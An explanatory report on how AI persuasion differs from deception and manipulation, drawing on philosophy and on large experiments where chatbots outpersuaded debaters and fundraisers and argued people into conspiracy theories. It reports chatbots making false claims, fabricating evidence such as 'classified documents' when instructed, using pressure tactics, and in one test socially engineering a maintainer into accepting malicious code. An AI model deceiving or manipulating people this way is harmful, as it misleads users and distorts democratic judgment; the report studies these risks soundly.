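# Telling AI persuasion apart from deception and manipulation

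## What counts as persuasion, deception and manipulation

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now influence people in many settings. Chatbots argue with voters, raise money for charities and keep lonely users company, and criminals use them to run romance scams. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran dozens of studies of AI influence with more than 80,000 participants in two years, according to AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). Much of this work is called "AI persuasion", but the term covers very different kinds of influence. One chatbot may change a voter's mind with true facts, while another poses as a widowed engineer looking for love. Philosophers have separate words for these kinds of influence, and have argued for decades about where one ends and the next begins.

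Suppose Marta wants her neighbour Owen to give £50 to the local food bank, and any of three approaches would get him to do it. She could tell him, truthfully, that the food bank's freezer has broken and a new one costs £400, and offer to show him the quote. She could tell him that a local firm will double every gift this week, when no firm has offered anything. Or she could remind him, truthfully, that she drove his mother to hospital every day last winter, and add with a sigh that she had not expected to have to ask him twice.

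All three versions are forms of influence, which covers any way of changing what someone believes, wants or does. Marta uses persuasion when she tells Owen about the broken freezer, because she offers reasons he can inspect and reject. He can read the quote, or decide that freezers are the council's responsibility. She uses deception when she invents the firm, because she causes him to hold a false belief. Lying is the most obvious way to deceive someone, but there are others. Marta could say that a firm "has doubled gifts before", which is true of one week in 2019 but leaves Owen to draw the wrong conclusion, or she could write to him in the name of the food bank's director. Her sigh is manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's judgment. Nothing she says is false, but she gets Owen thinking about his debt to her instead of whether the food bank needs £50. Threatening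 to report Owen's illegal extension unless he pays would be coercion, which *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes as influence by "irresistible incentives".

If Marta had misread a letter from the firm, Owen would hold the same false belief, but most people would say she was mistaken and had not deceived him. Cases like this support the traditional view that a deceiver must intend to mislead. In *Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, Krstić instead proposes distinguishing deception from accident by the behaviour's function, as biologists do with animals and plants that mislead without intending anything. A definition of that kind could also cover machines.

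### What makes influence manipulative

Manipulation is harder to define than deception, and no definition is generally accepted. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026) starts from a list of tactics. In his example, Irving wants Tonya to change her plans and has failed to convince her with reasons. He might then charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag, threaten to sulk, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his. Most people would call most of these tactics manipulation. Noggle sorts definitions of manipulation into three rough families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as a kind of trickery, or as a kind of pressure.

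Taken literally, bypassing reason means causing behaviour without any input from deliberation. A subliminal message that made cinemagoers buy a drink would do this, though Noggle thinks such messages almost certainly do not work as well as their reputation suggests. On this literal reading, Irving's sulking would not count as manipulation, because Tonya thinks about it before she gives in. A milder version requires only that the influence be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whose 2019 account has been especially influential, hold that a manipulated person is not aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. This fits framing effects well. Patients seem more willing to choose an operation when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when the same operation is described as having a 10% fatality rate, and few of them notice that the wording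 influenced them.

Defining manipulation as hidden, non-rational influence fits nagging badly, because nagging can be manipulative without being hidden. A teenager who asks for a new phone eleven times in a weekend hides neither the influence nor its purpose, and the parent who gives in knows exactly why. Without the secrecy requirement, every non-rational influence would count as manipulation. A job candidate in a good suit would then be manipulating the interview panel, since one day's clothes are poor evidence of what a person is usually like. If some appeals to feeling are rational, the definition has to say which ones, and that is more or less the original question. In Massimo Renzo's more careful version, the manipulator exploits the target's reasoning instead of bypassing it. The target still responds to reasons, but the manipulator arranges for her to do so badly. Noggle's worry about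 this whole approach is that "reasons" may mean moral reasons, prudent ones, or the reasons a person takes herself to have, and whether an influence counts as manipulation may depend on which is meant.

On the trickery account, which Noggle himself defended in 1996, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short when it is false, an emotion when it does not suit the situation, and attention when it dwells on something that matters little to the choice at hand. Shakespeare's Iago does all of this to Othello. Marta does it on a smaller scale with her sigh, if the guilt Owen feels is out of proportion to a £50 favour. The account's defenders disagree about whose standard counts. Claudia Mills holds that manipulators must know their reasons are bad, so Marta has not manipulated Owen if she sincerely thinks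 he should feel dreadful. Others apply an objective standard, under which she may have manipulated him even if she was sincere.

The account doesn't cover honest pressure. Suppose a group of teenagers tell a friend that he can smoke with them or find other company, and they mean it. He believes nothing false, and his fear of losing them is justified, because he will lose them if he refuses. They haven't tricked him, yet nearly everyone counts peer pressure as a manipulative tactic.

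Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King built their account in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) around cases like that of a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient remains unconvinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with her. Such influence lies on a scale between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. Iago is also a difficulty for this account, because he puts no pressure on anyone when he leaves Desdemona's handkerchief where it will mislead Othello. Most writers who stress pressure can accept this, because they claim only that pressure is one of several ways to manipulate people.

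Joel Rudinow joined the two accounts with an "or" in 1978, saying that a manipulator uses deception or plays on a supposed weakness of the target. That covers more cases than either account alone, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for two things. Noggle's recent answer is that both kinds of manipulation work by inducing a mistake: trickery produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure leads people to act against their own better judgment. The claim about pressure is doubtful, because the boy who smokes to keep his friends may have thought it over and decided that keeping them is worth smoking. Shlomo Cohen, a philosopher at Ben-Gurion University, has given up on a strict definition. He treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as playing on psychological weaknesses and lack of transparency, which an act can have to a greater or lesser degree, so on his view manipulation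 has no sharp boundary.

### Whether manipulation is always wrong

Calling someone manipulative is normally a criticism. Manipulation often harms people, which is the simplest explanation for the criticism, but it can also do them good. In one of Noggle's examples, Tonya has resolved to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. She is better off as a result, but it still seems that Irving would have done better to find another way. This suggests that something other than harm was wrong with his tactic.

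A popular view is that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, the capacity to run one's own life. Tonya's case is awkward for this view too, because Irving helps her carry out a decision she made for herself. One can answer that he undermines her autonomy for an evening but strengthens it over the years. Sarah Buss objects more generally that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much everyday manipulation, especially in courtship, is harmless or even valuable. Mills argues that the fault lies in the manipulator's attitude. Manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers" and will use a bad one as readily as a good one if it moves the person. In doing so, they treat other people as equipment. Sophie Gibert denies that manipulation is wrong in itself. On her view, when it is wrong, this is because it infringes some other right.

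Hardly anyone thinks manipulation is always wrong. If Tonya has hidden a bomb in the city and Irving has to interrogate her to find it, few people would tell him not to use guilt trips. Philosophers disagree about whether any objection to manipulation remains in such a case. One view is that manipulation always counts against an act but can be outweighed, which makes it a *pro tanto* wrong. Another is that there is only a presumption against manipulation, which can lapse completely, as it does for a footballer's feint. Marcia Baron combines the two views, holding that the presumption lapses in some settings and can be outweighed by stronger considerations in others. Cohen goes further than most and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, arguing that a great deal of it merely smooths over social awkwardness.

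So saying that an AI system manipulated someone describes how the influence worked. It gives a reason to suspect wrongdoing, though a weaker one if Cohen is right. Similarly, collecting for a good cause doesn't make Marta's sigh an argument.

### How deception and manipulation are related

Although Marta's lie and her sigh look like different offences, several philosophers have held that one is a kind of the other. They disagree about which is the broader category.

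In 1980, Robert Goodin treated all manipulation as deceptive, and Radim Bělohrad has since given the view its fullest defence. Bělohrad argues that manipulators always conceal their true intentions, and that concealing them is deception because it gives the other person a false belief about those intentions. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, rejects both claims.

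Cohen disputes the claim that manipulation must be concealed, using the example of a mother who objects to a minor decision in her grown daughter's life. The mother asks how her daughter can do this after all she went through to raise her. The daughter sees through the tactic and gives in anyway. Bělohrad replies to such examples that the manipulator could not openly announce what she was doing and still succeed. Cohen answers with open-label placebos, dummy pills that doctors prescribe as dummy pills and that still seem to help. Bělohrad also replies that an influence people see through but cannot resist is really coercion. Cohen responds with the example of drug companies that send attractive sales representatives to charm doctors. The doctors know why the representatives are so attentive, and the charm still works well enough for the companies to keep paying for it, yet nobody would say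 the doctors were coerced. Placebos are an odd example of manipulation because the patient agrees to take them, but the sales representatives are harder for Bělohrad to answer.

Cohen's argument against the other step is weaker. Nicole has a neighbour, Isaac, who has felt worthless since a stroke. She needs a shelf and could buy one, but she asks Isaac to build it because she knows he is proud of his carpentry and fond of her. He believes she came because she needed his help, but she came to help him. Cohen calls this manipulation without deception because what Nicole said was true and neighbours do not owe each other an account of their motives. He says the same of a company that colours its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, which leads customers to believe, falsely, that the pills are stronger. Anyone who counts causing a false belief on purpose as deception will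 answer that Nicole deceived Isaac out of kindness and the company deceived its customers for money. The daughter's case avoids this dispute because she ends up with no false belief, so it is enough to refute the view that all manipulation is deception.

The reverse view, that deception is a kind of manipulation, follows naturally from the trickery account, because a false belief is a faulty state of mind and a deceiver causes it. Krstić and Saville (2019), in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, argue for it differently. They respond to an earlier paper by Cohen, which held that deception feeds false material into a person's judgment while manipulation interferes with how the judgment works. They object that one can deceive an uncertain person without giving her any false premise, so long as one manipulates her response, and that some manipulators use the victim's reasoning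 without disturbing it. They conclude that deception under uncertainty consists in covert manipulation. Their view accounts for the remark that a firm "has doubled gifts before". Owen, unsure whether the offer still stands, learns nothing false, but Marta steers him to the wrong guess.

In Cohen's best counterexample to the trickery account, a stranger at a street corner asks Smith, who is in a foul mood, whether this is the way to the market. Smith knows that it is, but a true answer might lead to a conversation, so he snaps that he has no idea. Cohen thinks Smith has lied to the stranger and deceived him but has not manipulated him, because manipulation takes some attention to how the target's mind works, and Smith only wants to be rid of the man. His lie takes effect as automatically as the truth would have. Cohen concedes that this is no proof. A defender of the trickery account can insist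 that Smith gave the stranger a false belief, and that our reluctance to say "manipulated" is just a habit of speech. But if "manipulated" is to mean anything more than "misled", that reluctance seems worth respecting. Cohen also concludes that a misleading truth may be more manipulative than a lie, because the speaker has to work out what the hearer will infer from it.

The remaining view, which is Cohen's own, is that deception and manipulation overlap. The mother manipulates without deceiving, Smith deceives without manipulating, and Iago does both. The definitions given above for Marta and Owen follow this view, and there is a practical reason to use it for AI. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on large language models (the systems behind chatbots), Jones and Bergen (2024) class deception as a form of manipulation. They count as deception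 any output that leads people into false beliefs, whether or not anything intended it. By these definitions, a chatbot that gets the date of a battle wrong and is believed has manipulated someone. Jones and Bergen grant that such errors might be better labelled "incidental falsehoods", and they reserve "strategic deception" for systems that mislead selectively, when instructions or rewards favour it. If the two categories merely overlap, the error doesn't show whether the chatbot manipulated the person, which depends on how it influenced them.

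### Two uses of the word "persuasion"

Researchers who study AI mostly use "persuasion" more broadly than the freezer example suggests. Jones and Bergen define it as any influence that appeals to a person's decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. On this definition, rational persuasion and manipulation are both kinds of persuasion, and deception is a kind of manipulation. They find it useful to have a word that is broader than rational argument but narrower than influence, which also includes coercion. They add that people and AI systems told by an experimenter to change someone's mind will probably use both fair and unfair methods, and that there may be no clear line between the two, as when a speaker picks only the facts that support their case. They also note that most of the literature on AI already uses the word this way. El-Sayed and colleagues, a group centred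 on Google DeepMind, do the same, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence for exercise and shames the client about his body in the same session.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, defines persuasion even more broadly, as a loose family of abilities for getting people to do what one wants, explicitly including deception. A later article, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), includes lying, emotional manipulation, pressure and true but misleading statements. It also includes changing what people expect others to do, for instance by convincing a general that all the other generals support a coup. It excludes crude coercion, such as a robot with a gun. AISI prefers "influence" as its general term, but it also uses "persuade" in the wider sense. In one of its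 own tests, a model used social engineering (getting people to grant access, money or information by false pretences) to "persuade" the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code.

Others, including Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, use "persuasion" only for giving reasons. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, does the same in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. For Simon, to persuade people is to give them reasons that they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation "forgoes that process by deceiving people". That contrast doesn't cover Marta's sigh, which gives no good reason and deceives nobody. The disagreement over the word is fairly minor, since Susser also co-authored the paper by El-Sayed and colleagues, which notes his narrower usage and adopts the broad one.

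The choice still affects how one interprets a result. Linch rates the AI systems of mid-2026 somewhere between professional and peak human level in laboratory settings, where most studies measure a change of attitude after one text conversation. Linch puts them between the median person and the professional in the real world, an estimate meant to cover long relationships, social engineering and movement building. A reader who sees only the word "persuasive" cannot tell which of these abilities someone has measured. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to get people to do something is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them true evidence of it. He also claims, without offering data, that most actual persuasion works like this. But if an AI system changes minds in that way, one can infer little from its success about how well it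 could lie, or from a successful romance scam about how well a chatbot argues.

For that reason, this report uses "persuasion" from here on in the narrow sense of influence by reasons or evidence that the other person can inspect and reject. "Influence" is the general word, and we note where a researcher uses "persuasion" more broadly. Jones and Bergen's point about selective facts remains a difficulty for the narrow sense, because a listener can't inspect facts that the speaker left out. If both sides know that the speaker is an advocate, a one-sided case is still persuasion, since the listener can allow for the bias and look for the missing facts. If the speaker poses as an impartial adviser, or chooses true facts so as to leave a false impression, it is deception.

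### Four questions to put to every case

Anne Barnhill has suggested that in applied ethics it often matters less to agree on a definition of manipulation than to pick out the feature of an influence that prompted the charge, and to ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. Four questions do this for AI:

1. Was anything said or implied false?
2. Did the influence work through reasons the person could weigh?
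3. Was the source or aim hidden?
4. Would it have survived full disclosure?

If the answer to the question about falsehood is yes, and the person believed the falsehood, that points to deception. The word "implied" covers the firm that doubled gifts in 2019 and the letter in the director's name. But finding a falsehood is not enough to show what moved the person. If Marta gets the price of the freezer wrong by £10, Owen believes something false but has still given his money for a good reason.

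Persuasion differs from manipulation in that it gives reasons, and a reason has to bear on the matter at hand. Owen can reflect on the winter when Marta drove his mother to hospital, but that is not evidence about the food bank. Someone who gives because he believes the person asking is extraordinary, which is the mark of charisma, isn't weighing the case either. One influence often contains both kinds of appeal, as the fitness coach's does, and classifying it then requires evidence of which appeal had the effect.

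Concealment is not always deception. For example, a shopper need not tell a stallholder why he wants a vase. Cohen adopts Thomas Carson's rule that withholding information can amount to deception where there is a clear expectation, promise or professional duty to provide it. Judging whether a hidden source or aim is deceptive therefore also requires asking what the person was entitled to expect, which differs between an advertisement and a letter from their doctor.

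An influence passes the disclosure test if it would still have worked had the person known all the relevant facts about its source, aim and truth. Alan Strudler had an earlier version of this idea. He thought that an influence is manipulative if it "has the desired effect only because the person is unaware" of how it came about. The appeal for the freezer passes the test because there is nothing left to disclose. The example of the invented firm fails because the influence would not have worked if the person had known the firm was invented.

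Neither passing nor failing is enough to judge an influence. The mother's guilt trip and the drug companies' charm pass because they work even on people who know about them, so an influence can still work after disclosure and be manipulative. Nicole's request might well fail, since Isaac could refuse to build the shelf if he knew the request was charity toward him, yet few would hold her silence against her. A sound argument may also fail if the listener dislikes whoever turns out to have made it. Failure does show that the influence depended on something the person did not know, and the remaining question is what that was.

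The test also concerns something that did not happen, so it is easy to answer by guessing. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers tell some people the facts and withhold them from others. If nobody has run one, the next best evidence is what people did when they learned the facts.

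## AI against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

Most of the largest experiments on AI influence concern politics, and two sets of them appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models instructed to change their minds. The average set-up moved opinions by about 9 percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100. Of eight strategies, telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than 1 point. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can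 persuade voters* that the American conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points, more than political advertising usually does, and that about a third of the change remained a month later. These chatbots also relied mainly on factual claims, most of them accurate.

Neither set of experiments showed whether AI could beat people who are good at changing minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, using four preregistered experiments (they filed their plans before collecting data) with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The title uses "persuade" in the broad sense, because the researchers measured how much people were swayed, not whether good reasons swayed them.

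### How the experiments worked

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel whose members do studies for pay. In the first three experiments, each participant began by rating a policy stance, such as raising the UK's state pension age or keeping the monarchy despite its cost to taxpayers. The rating was the average of three questions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly paired the participant with a human or an AI, and the two took turns sending messages, typically for about 14 minutes. Participants could leave after the second turn. At the end, they answered the same three questions again.

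Some participants formed an active control group, which instead had an equally long conversation with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, unrelated subject. People's answers can drift a little when they see the same question twice, and comparison with this group removes that drift. An effect of 8 pp therefore means that people ended up 8 points closer to the stance than similar people who had talked about something else.

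The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human or AI. They also didn't ask participants to guess, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. Withholding the partner's identity made the contest fair, since neither side gained or lost from being labeled human or AI, but it also means the experiments can't show how well the AI would have done if people had known it was an AI.

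Participants in the election experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, and their views still moved. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less effective. Perceived bias may matter more than knowing that the source is an AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among economists and was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. So AI would probably still be more persuasive than humans if people were told it was an AI, but perhaps not if they were told that somebody had tuned it to favour one party.

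### AI's lead over each group

The AI side consisted of leading models of the time, including versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, all prompted to argue with information. They faced four groups of people:

- *Random laypeople* were 132 Prolific members, paid £12 an hour with a £10 bonus for the best tenth.
- *Tournament winners* were the 87 best performers from a four-round contest that began with 1,154 people. They competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned more for every conversation in which they did well relative to the AI.
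- *Elite debaters* were 56 people who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, among them four world champions. They chose the stances that everyone would argue, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation.
- *Professional canvassers* were 19 fundraisers from a British firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations behind them. They earned £140 an hour and had the issues a week in advance.

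| Human persuaders | Change they produced (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Each lead has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 pp either way, so chance does not explain any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues made 318 estimates for individual human persuaders in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI's average of 13.9 pp. The best individual, a coached debater, reached 9.9 pp. AI led on all ten issues, but its lead was much larger among people who initially opposed the stance than among those who already leaned towards it.

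The last row of the table shows a second attempt by 43 of the debaters, after two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. In the second attempt they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could easily be chance.

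Some of the rules put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. To keep AI-written text out of the human messages, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers could reply faster than these rules allowed. The people in each pair were also strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust, or to face-to-face conversation. They add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

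### Raising money for Save the Children

Attitudes are cheap to change, so the fourth experiment used money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. In the revised paper, AI raised giving by 21.3 pp of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6 pp, or about 21p and 7p per person. (The paper's first version put the figures at 17.2 and 6.4 pp.)

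The researchers had instructed the AI to explain what donations achieve, which sounds like persuasion in the narrow sense. But participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, including emotional appeals and anticipated regret. One of the largest gaps was for "commitment escalation", an old sales technique of working up from a small agreement to a bigger one without giving anyone a reason to think the charity is effective.

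These ratings are weak evidence that the AI manipulated anyone. People also found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, and someone who has just enjoyed a conversation may rate their partner higher on every question. But the ratings leave it unclear whether the facts about the charity's work, the pleasant conversation or the gradual commitment produced the extra 14p. The sum was also tiny, and participants had only just received the money, so the result doesn't show that an AI could persuade people to set up a standing order.

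### Why the number of claims mattered

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to write about as briefly and as slowly as a debater. That version had no lead over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 pp, with a margin of error of about 1.7 pp).

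The researchers favour claim density as the explanation, meaning the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the restricted one about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in average effect. The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 would help about as much as going from 15 to 30. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between humans and AI. Participants' ratings fit this account. Restricting the AI lowered ratings of its arguments and of how much participants had learned by nearly 12 pp each, but lowered ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by only about half as much.

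The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had already found a similar pattern, with each extra claim associated with about 0.3 percentage points more attitude change. The election researchers tested this more directly by telling a chatbot to use no facts, and its effect fell substantially, according to the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*. The commentary also notes that people don't persuade each other mainly with information, so AI may be winning by a method that humans seldom rely on.

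Claim density is probably not the whole explanation. The 89% figure describes the averages of a few groups, which always line up more neatly than individual conversations do. The restricted AI was also slower and briefer, and either could have made it less persuasive, apart from the loss of claims. The reported increase implies that the coached debaters went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them, so the debaters must have persuaded people more with each claim or also moved them in some other way.

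### How much of the effect was deception

Some of the factual claims the AIs used to change minds were false, so these experiments don't seem to be a clear case of persuasion in the narrow sense. In the 2025 experiments, automated checks rated 19% of claims as inaccurate. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

People did not seem to notice when claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the share of false claims in a conversation with how much the participant felt lied to, and found a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Accuracy did not seem to make claims more effective either, since the total number of claims predicted attitude change better than the number of accurate claims did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the count of accurate claims includes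 the automated checker's mistakes, and a noisier count predicts less well. Still, if participants had been screening out false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) adds that having the truth on their side helped human persuaders more than it helped AI.

The falsehoods were not necessarily what made AI effective. In the 2025 experiments, conversations with more false claims were no more effective after controlling for the total number of claims. A model told to make things up also did no better than one told simply to use information. This was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, but the result agrees with the rest of the evidence.

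False claims seem to have worked about as well as true ones. If so, the share of the effect due to false claims would roughly match the share of claims that were false, and the rest would be due to true claims. About a fifth of claims were false in the 2025 experiments overall, and 30% were false in the set-ups that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would be the most effective.

The result of the disclosure test is less comfortable, because people would have to be told that a fifth of what they were reading was wrong. Someone who learned that might discount a fifth of the argument, or might stop believing any of it. I expect many people would stop believing a human salesman entirely if they caught him making seven false claims in a quarter of an hour.

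Whether the false claims count as deception depends on whether deception requires intention. Nobody told the models to lie, apart from that one group. Vargiu and Nai point out that the election chatbots were instructed to stay factual but still made false claims, and made more of them when arguing for right-leaning candidates. On the traditional view these are mistakes, like Marta misreading the firm's letter. On Krstić's functional view they would be deception if training for persuasiveness had favoured false claims because they change minds, even if nobody intended to deceive.

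There is some reason to suspect this, because the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to argue with information, compared with 78% under other instructions. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests a more innocent explanation, that a model asked for more and more facts runs out of reliable ones. The finding that false claims had no special persuasive power supports this explanation. On present evidence, most of the false claims were errors, but a campaign that knew the error rate and used the model anyway could hardly call them honest mistakes.

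### Whether a flood of claims is an offer of reasons

In a 14-minute conversation, 37 claims come to about one every 23 seconds, including the time the participant spends typing. Nobody can look up claims at that rate, so even if all of them were true, they may not have been reasons that anyone could inspect.

In the AI's favour, it made its claims in writing, so participants could reread them, ask about the doubtful ones or disagree. They were also free to check a claim the next day. People also accept most of what they know on trust. A patient who takes a doctor's word about a drug has been given a reason to believe it, even though she has not checked the trials.

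People may respond to the number of claims rather than their content. In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, whose work Hackenburg and colleagues cite, gave students either three or nine arguments for a new final-year exam. Students who would never have to sit the exam agreed more after reading nine arguments, even when the arguments were weak. Those who might have to sit it paid more attention to the quality of the arguments. A paid participant discussing the Parthenon Marbles with a stranger may be more like the students with nothing at stake.

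A person who can give 37 facts about the pension age has probably studied it, which is some reason to listen to her. The same inference fails for a language model, because it can produce 37 facts for raising the pension age and another 37 against. Participants who didn't know whether they were talking to a person couldn't allow for this difference. If the number of claims impressed them, then not knowing the source mattered, even though labelling the source of a single message seems to make no difference.

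When restricted to writing briefly and slowly, the AI still produced about 70% of its full effect. The extra length, speed and claims therefore accounted for at most around 30% of the effect, though for nearly all of the AI's lead over the best humans. Some of that 30% was presumably the ordinary effect of hearing more good arguments. An experiment that kept the number of claims fixed and varied their quality would show how closely people were reading.

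### Whether the conversations informed people

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that if AI wins by supplying more information, it could leave citizens better informed. Much political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so they argue for comparing AI's truthfulness with that of whatever it replaces. A voter who spends 15 minutes with an accurate chatbot instead of a misleading leaflet benefits, even if the chatbot argues for one side.

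They have doubts about this themselves, because the benefit depends on accuracy, which differed greatly between models, and because of information overload, where people receive more than they can use. Participants felt that they had learned more from the unrestricted AI, but they could barely tell an accurate conversation from an inaccurate one, so this feeling is poor evidence that they had.

Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University, is less hopeful. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes her comment on the 2025 experiments that persuasive fabrications with a political bias pose "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance". Her objection is strongest where the errors favour one side, as they did in the election experiments, because opposing chatbots then mislead voters unequally. It is weaker against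 models that are more accurate than the human campaigners they replace, and Hackenburg and colleagues found some that were. Their argument holds for those models, provided people know that they are hearing an advocate.

### What remained months later

In September 2026, the researchers followed up with their participants, about ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and about five months after those with the canvassers. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 and chose again how much to give, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the earlier conversation. Unlike the main experiments, the follow-up was not preregistered.

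The fall is steeper than one might have expected from the 2025 experiments, in which between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. Much of the difference may be due to the longer wait. The effects of the human persuaders also faded substantially. People forget good reasons as well as bad ones, and they hear other arguments in the meantime, so forgetting an argument within a year doesn't mean they were never really persuaded by it.

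A campaign could avoid much of the fading in persuasive effect by holding its conversations in the week before a vote. But it would first have to get voters to spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot, and Prolific members are paid about £12 an hour to do this in studies. Tadepalli (2026) finds no evidence so far of comparable effects outside such studies (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*).

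## Chatbots told to argue for truths and for falsehoods

In the political experiments, researchers asked chatbots for facts, but some of the claims they got were false. To measure how much falsehood adds to a chatbot's influence, researchers have to vary it deliberately. Some give a chatbot a true or a false conclusion to argue for and compare how much people's views change. Others keep the conclusion fixed and change what the chatbot may say to support it. These comparisons test different things, because a chatbot can defend a false conclusion with true facts.

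### Talking people into and out of conspiracy theories

The best-known experiments of this kind grew out of an attempt to correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, questioned the common view that evidence cannot change the minds of people who want to believe in a conspiracy. According to Carnegie Mellon University, users of their chatbot, now known as DebunkBot, explain a theory they believe and rate how strongly they believe it, and the chatbot replies with reasons to think it unlikely. Belief fell substantially and stayed lower. The Anti-Defamation League cites later research that attributes the effect mainly to the facts the chatbot supplied. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers also warned that the same technology could persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

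Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested that possibility in four experiments with 3,996 American adults, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and could continue only if they rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue against the theory ("debunking") or for it ("bunking"). In three of the four experiments, its instructions explicitly allowed it to invent evidence. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, so none of the effect came from mistaking it for a person.

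The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safety training. Arguing for a conspiracy theory ("bunking") raised belief in it by 13.7 points, and arguing against one ("debunking") lowered belief by 12.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. One participant initially rated their belief at 49 for the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The chatbot told this person about "classified documents" and laboratory tests that had found barium in the air, and the rating rose to 99. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, and its safeguards made little difference. Bunking raised belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9.

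There was no active control group, so any upward drift in people's ratings would inflate the bunking figure and shrink the debunking one. Also, not every theory in the experiments is plainly false. Some participants chose the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is much more plausible than a faked moon landing.

In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more and bunking moved 8% that far, a difference the averages don't show. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. But the scale may explain part of the difference. The debunking group started at about 55 on average, which leaves more room to fall than to rise, and nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points.

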